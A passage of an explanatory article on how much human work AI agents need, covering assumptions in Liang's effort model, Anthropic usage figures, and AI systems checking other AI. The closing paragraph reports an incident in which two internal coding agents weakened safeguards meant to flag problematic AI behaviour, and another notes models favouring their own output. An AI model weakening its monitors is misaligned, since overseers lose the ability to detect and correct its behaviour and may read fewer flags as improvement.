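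Liang acknowledges that the straight line follows from the assumptions. The simulations use the same assumptions, so they can't confirm it, and none of the outside studies Liang cites measured how human effort changes with the size of a task. Whether to believe the model therefore depends on how realistic its assumptions are.

One assumption is that decisions are roughly independent, so each needs its own explanation. In practice, a single instruction such as "use the same layout as our old site" can settle hundreds of them. Liang accepts that this could reduce the effort a lot, but expects the effort to stay close to proportional for large tasks.

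Another is that checking takes longer when there is more output. This is reasonable for a strategy paper, which somebody has to read, but much less so for a proof that a computer can check or a program with good tests. Liang points out that somebody still has to decide what the program should do.

The weakest assumption is probably that the AI learns nothing during a task. If a website takes 1,000 decisions to build and 300 of them are new, then at a constant share a website with 2,000 decisions would have 600 new ones. But if the AI learned from each answer, so that the hundredth decision had a 1 in 100 chance of being new and the thousandth a 1 in 1,000 chance, the smaller site would have seven or eight new decisions and the larger one about eight. Liang calls this kind of learning the most likely way for the model to fail, and wrote in March 2026 that no current system did it. However,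 agents can already keep notes of a user's corrections, which may have some of the same effect.

Liang also concedes that the share of new decisions shrinks over time as AI systems and their users gain experience. An office that asks for the same kind of report every month should have less to explain in December than in January. Liang's model may still describe each month's report correctly but poorly predict how much effort the office will need next year.

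Anthropic's data allow a rough comparison with real use. People were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks sent through its API, and in 67% on complex ones. If each decision needed a fixed amount of human work, there would be no difference. But nobody can approve every step of a task with thousands of steps, so people may have been checking less than they should. Both figures are also upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

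### When AI checks AI

If another AI can find and fix the errors, people may not need to. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer still had to decide, but the repair itself took no human work.

Suppose the letter-writing software gets 80 of 100 drafts right, and the vendor adds a second AI that fixes 15 of the 20 bad ones without spoiling any good ones. The product now gets 95 right. The office used to reach 95% with its staff's help, but the new 95% is standalone performance because the customer needs nobody to achieve it. A buyer who wants good letters has no reason to object that two programs wrote them.

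However, the first AI is still wrong 20% of the time, and the product's success rate no longer shows it. This becomes a problem when the work is unfamiliar to the checker. If the office starts writing letters about a new tax, and the checker catches only a quarter of the errors in them, bad letters rise from 5 in 100 to 15 even if the first AI's error rate stays the same. Two copies of the same model may also miss the same errors. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, a preference that would make a checker less reliable. The vendor can estimate the hidden errors by auditing the first AI's drafts.

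A checker that refers doubtful drafts to a person also creates some work by flagging good ones. Suppose it flags 75% of bad drafts and 5% of good ones. If the software gets 80% of drafts right, the checker flags 19 in every 100, of which 15 are bad. If the software improves to 98%, the checker flags about 6.4 in every 100, of which 1.5 are bad on average. The office has much less to repair, but most of the flags are now false alarms, and people who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking properly, which is close to the problem Bainbridge described.

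The AI being checked may also be able to interfere with the checker. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report of 20 October, two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A weakened checker raises fewer flags, so a company that counted flags could mistake the drop for an improvement in the AI.
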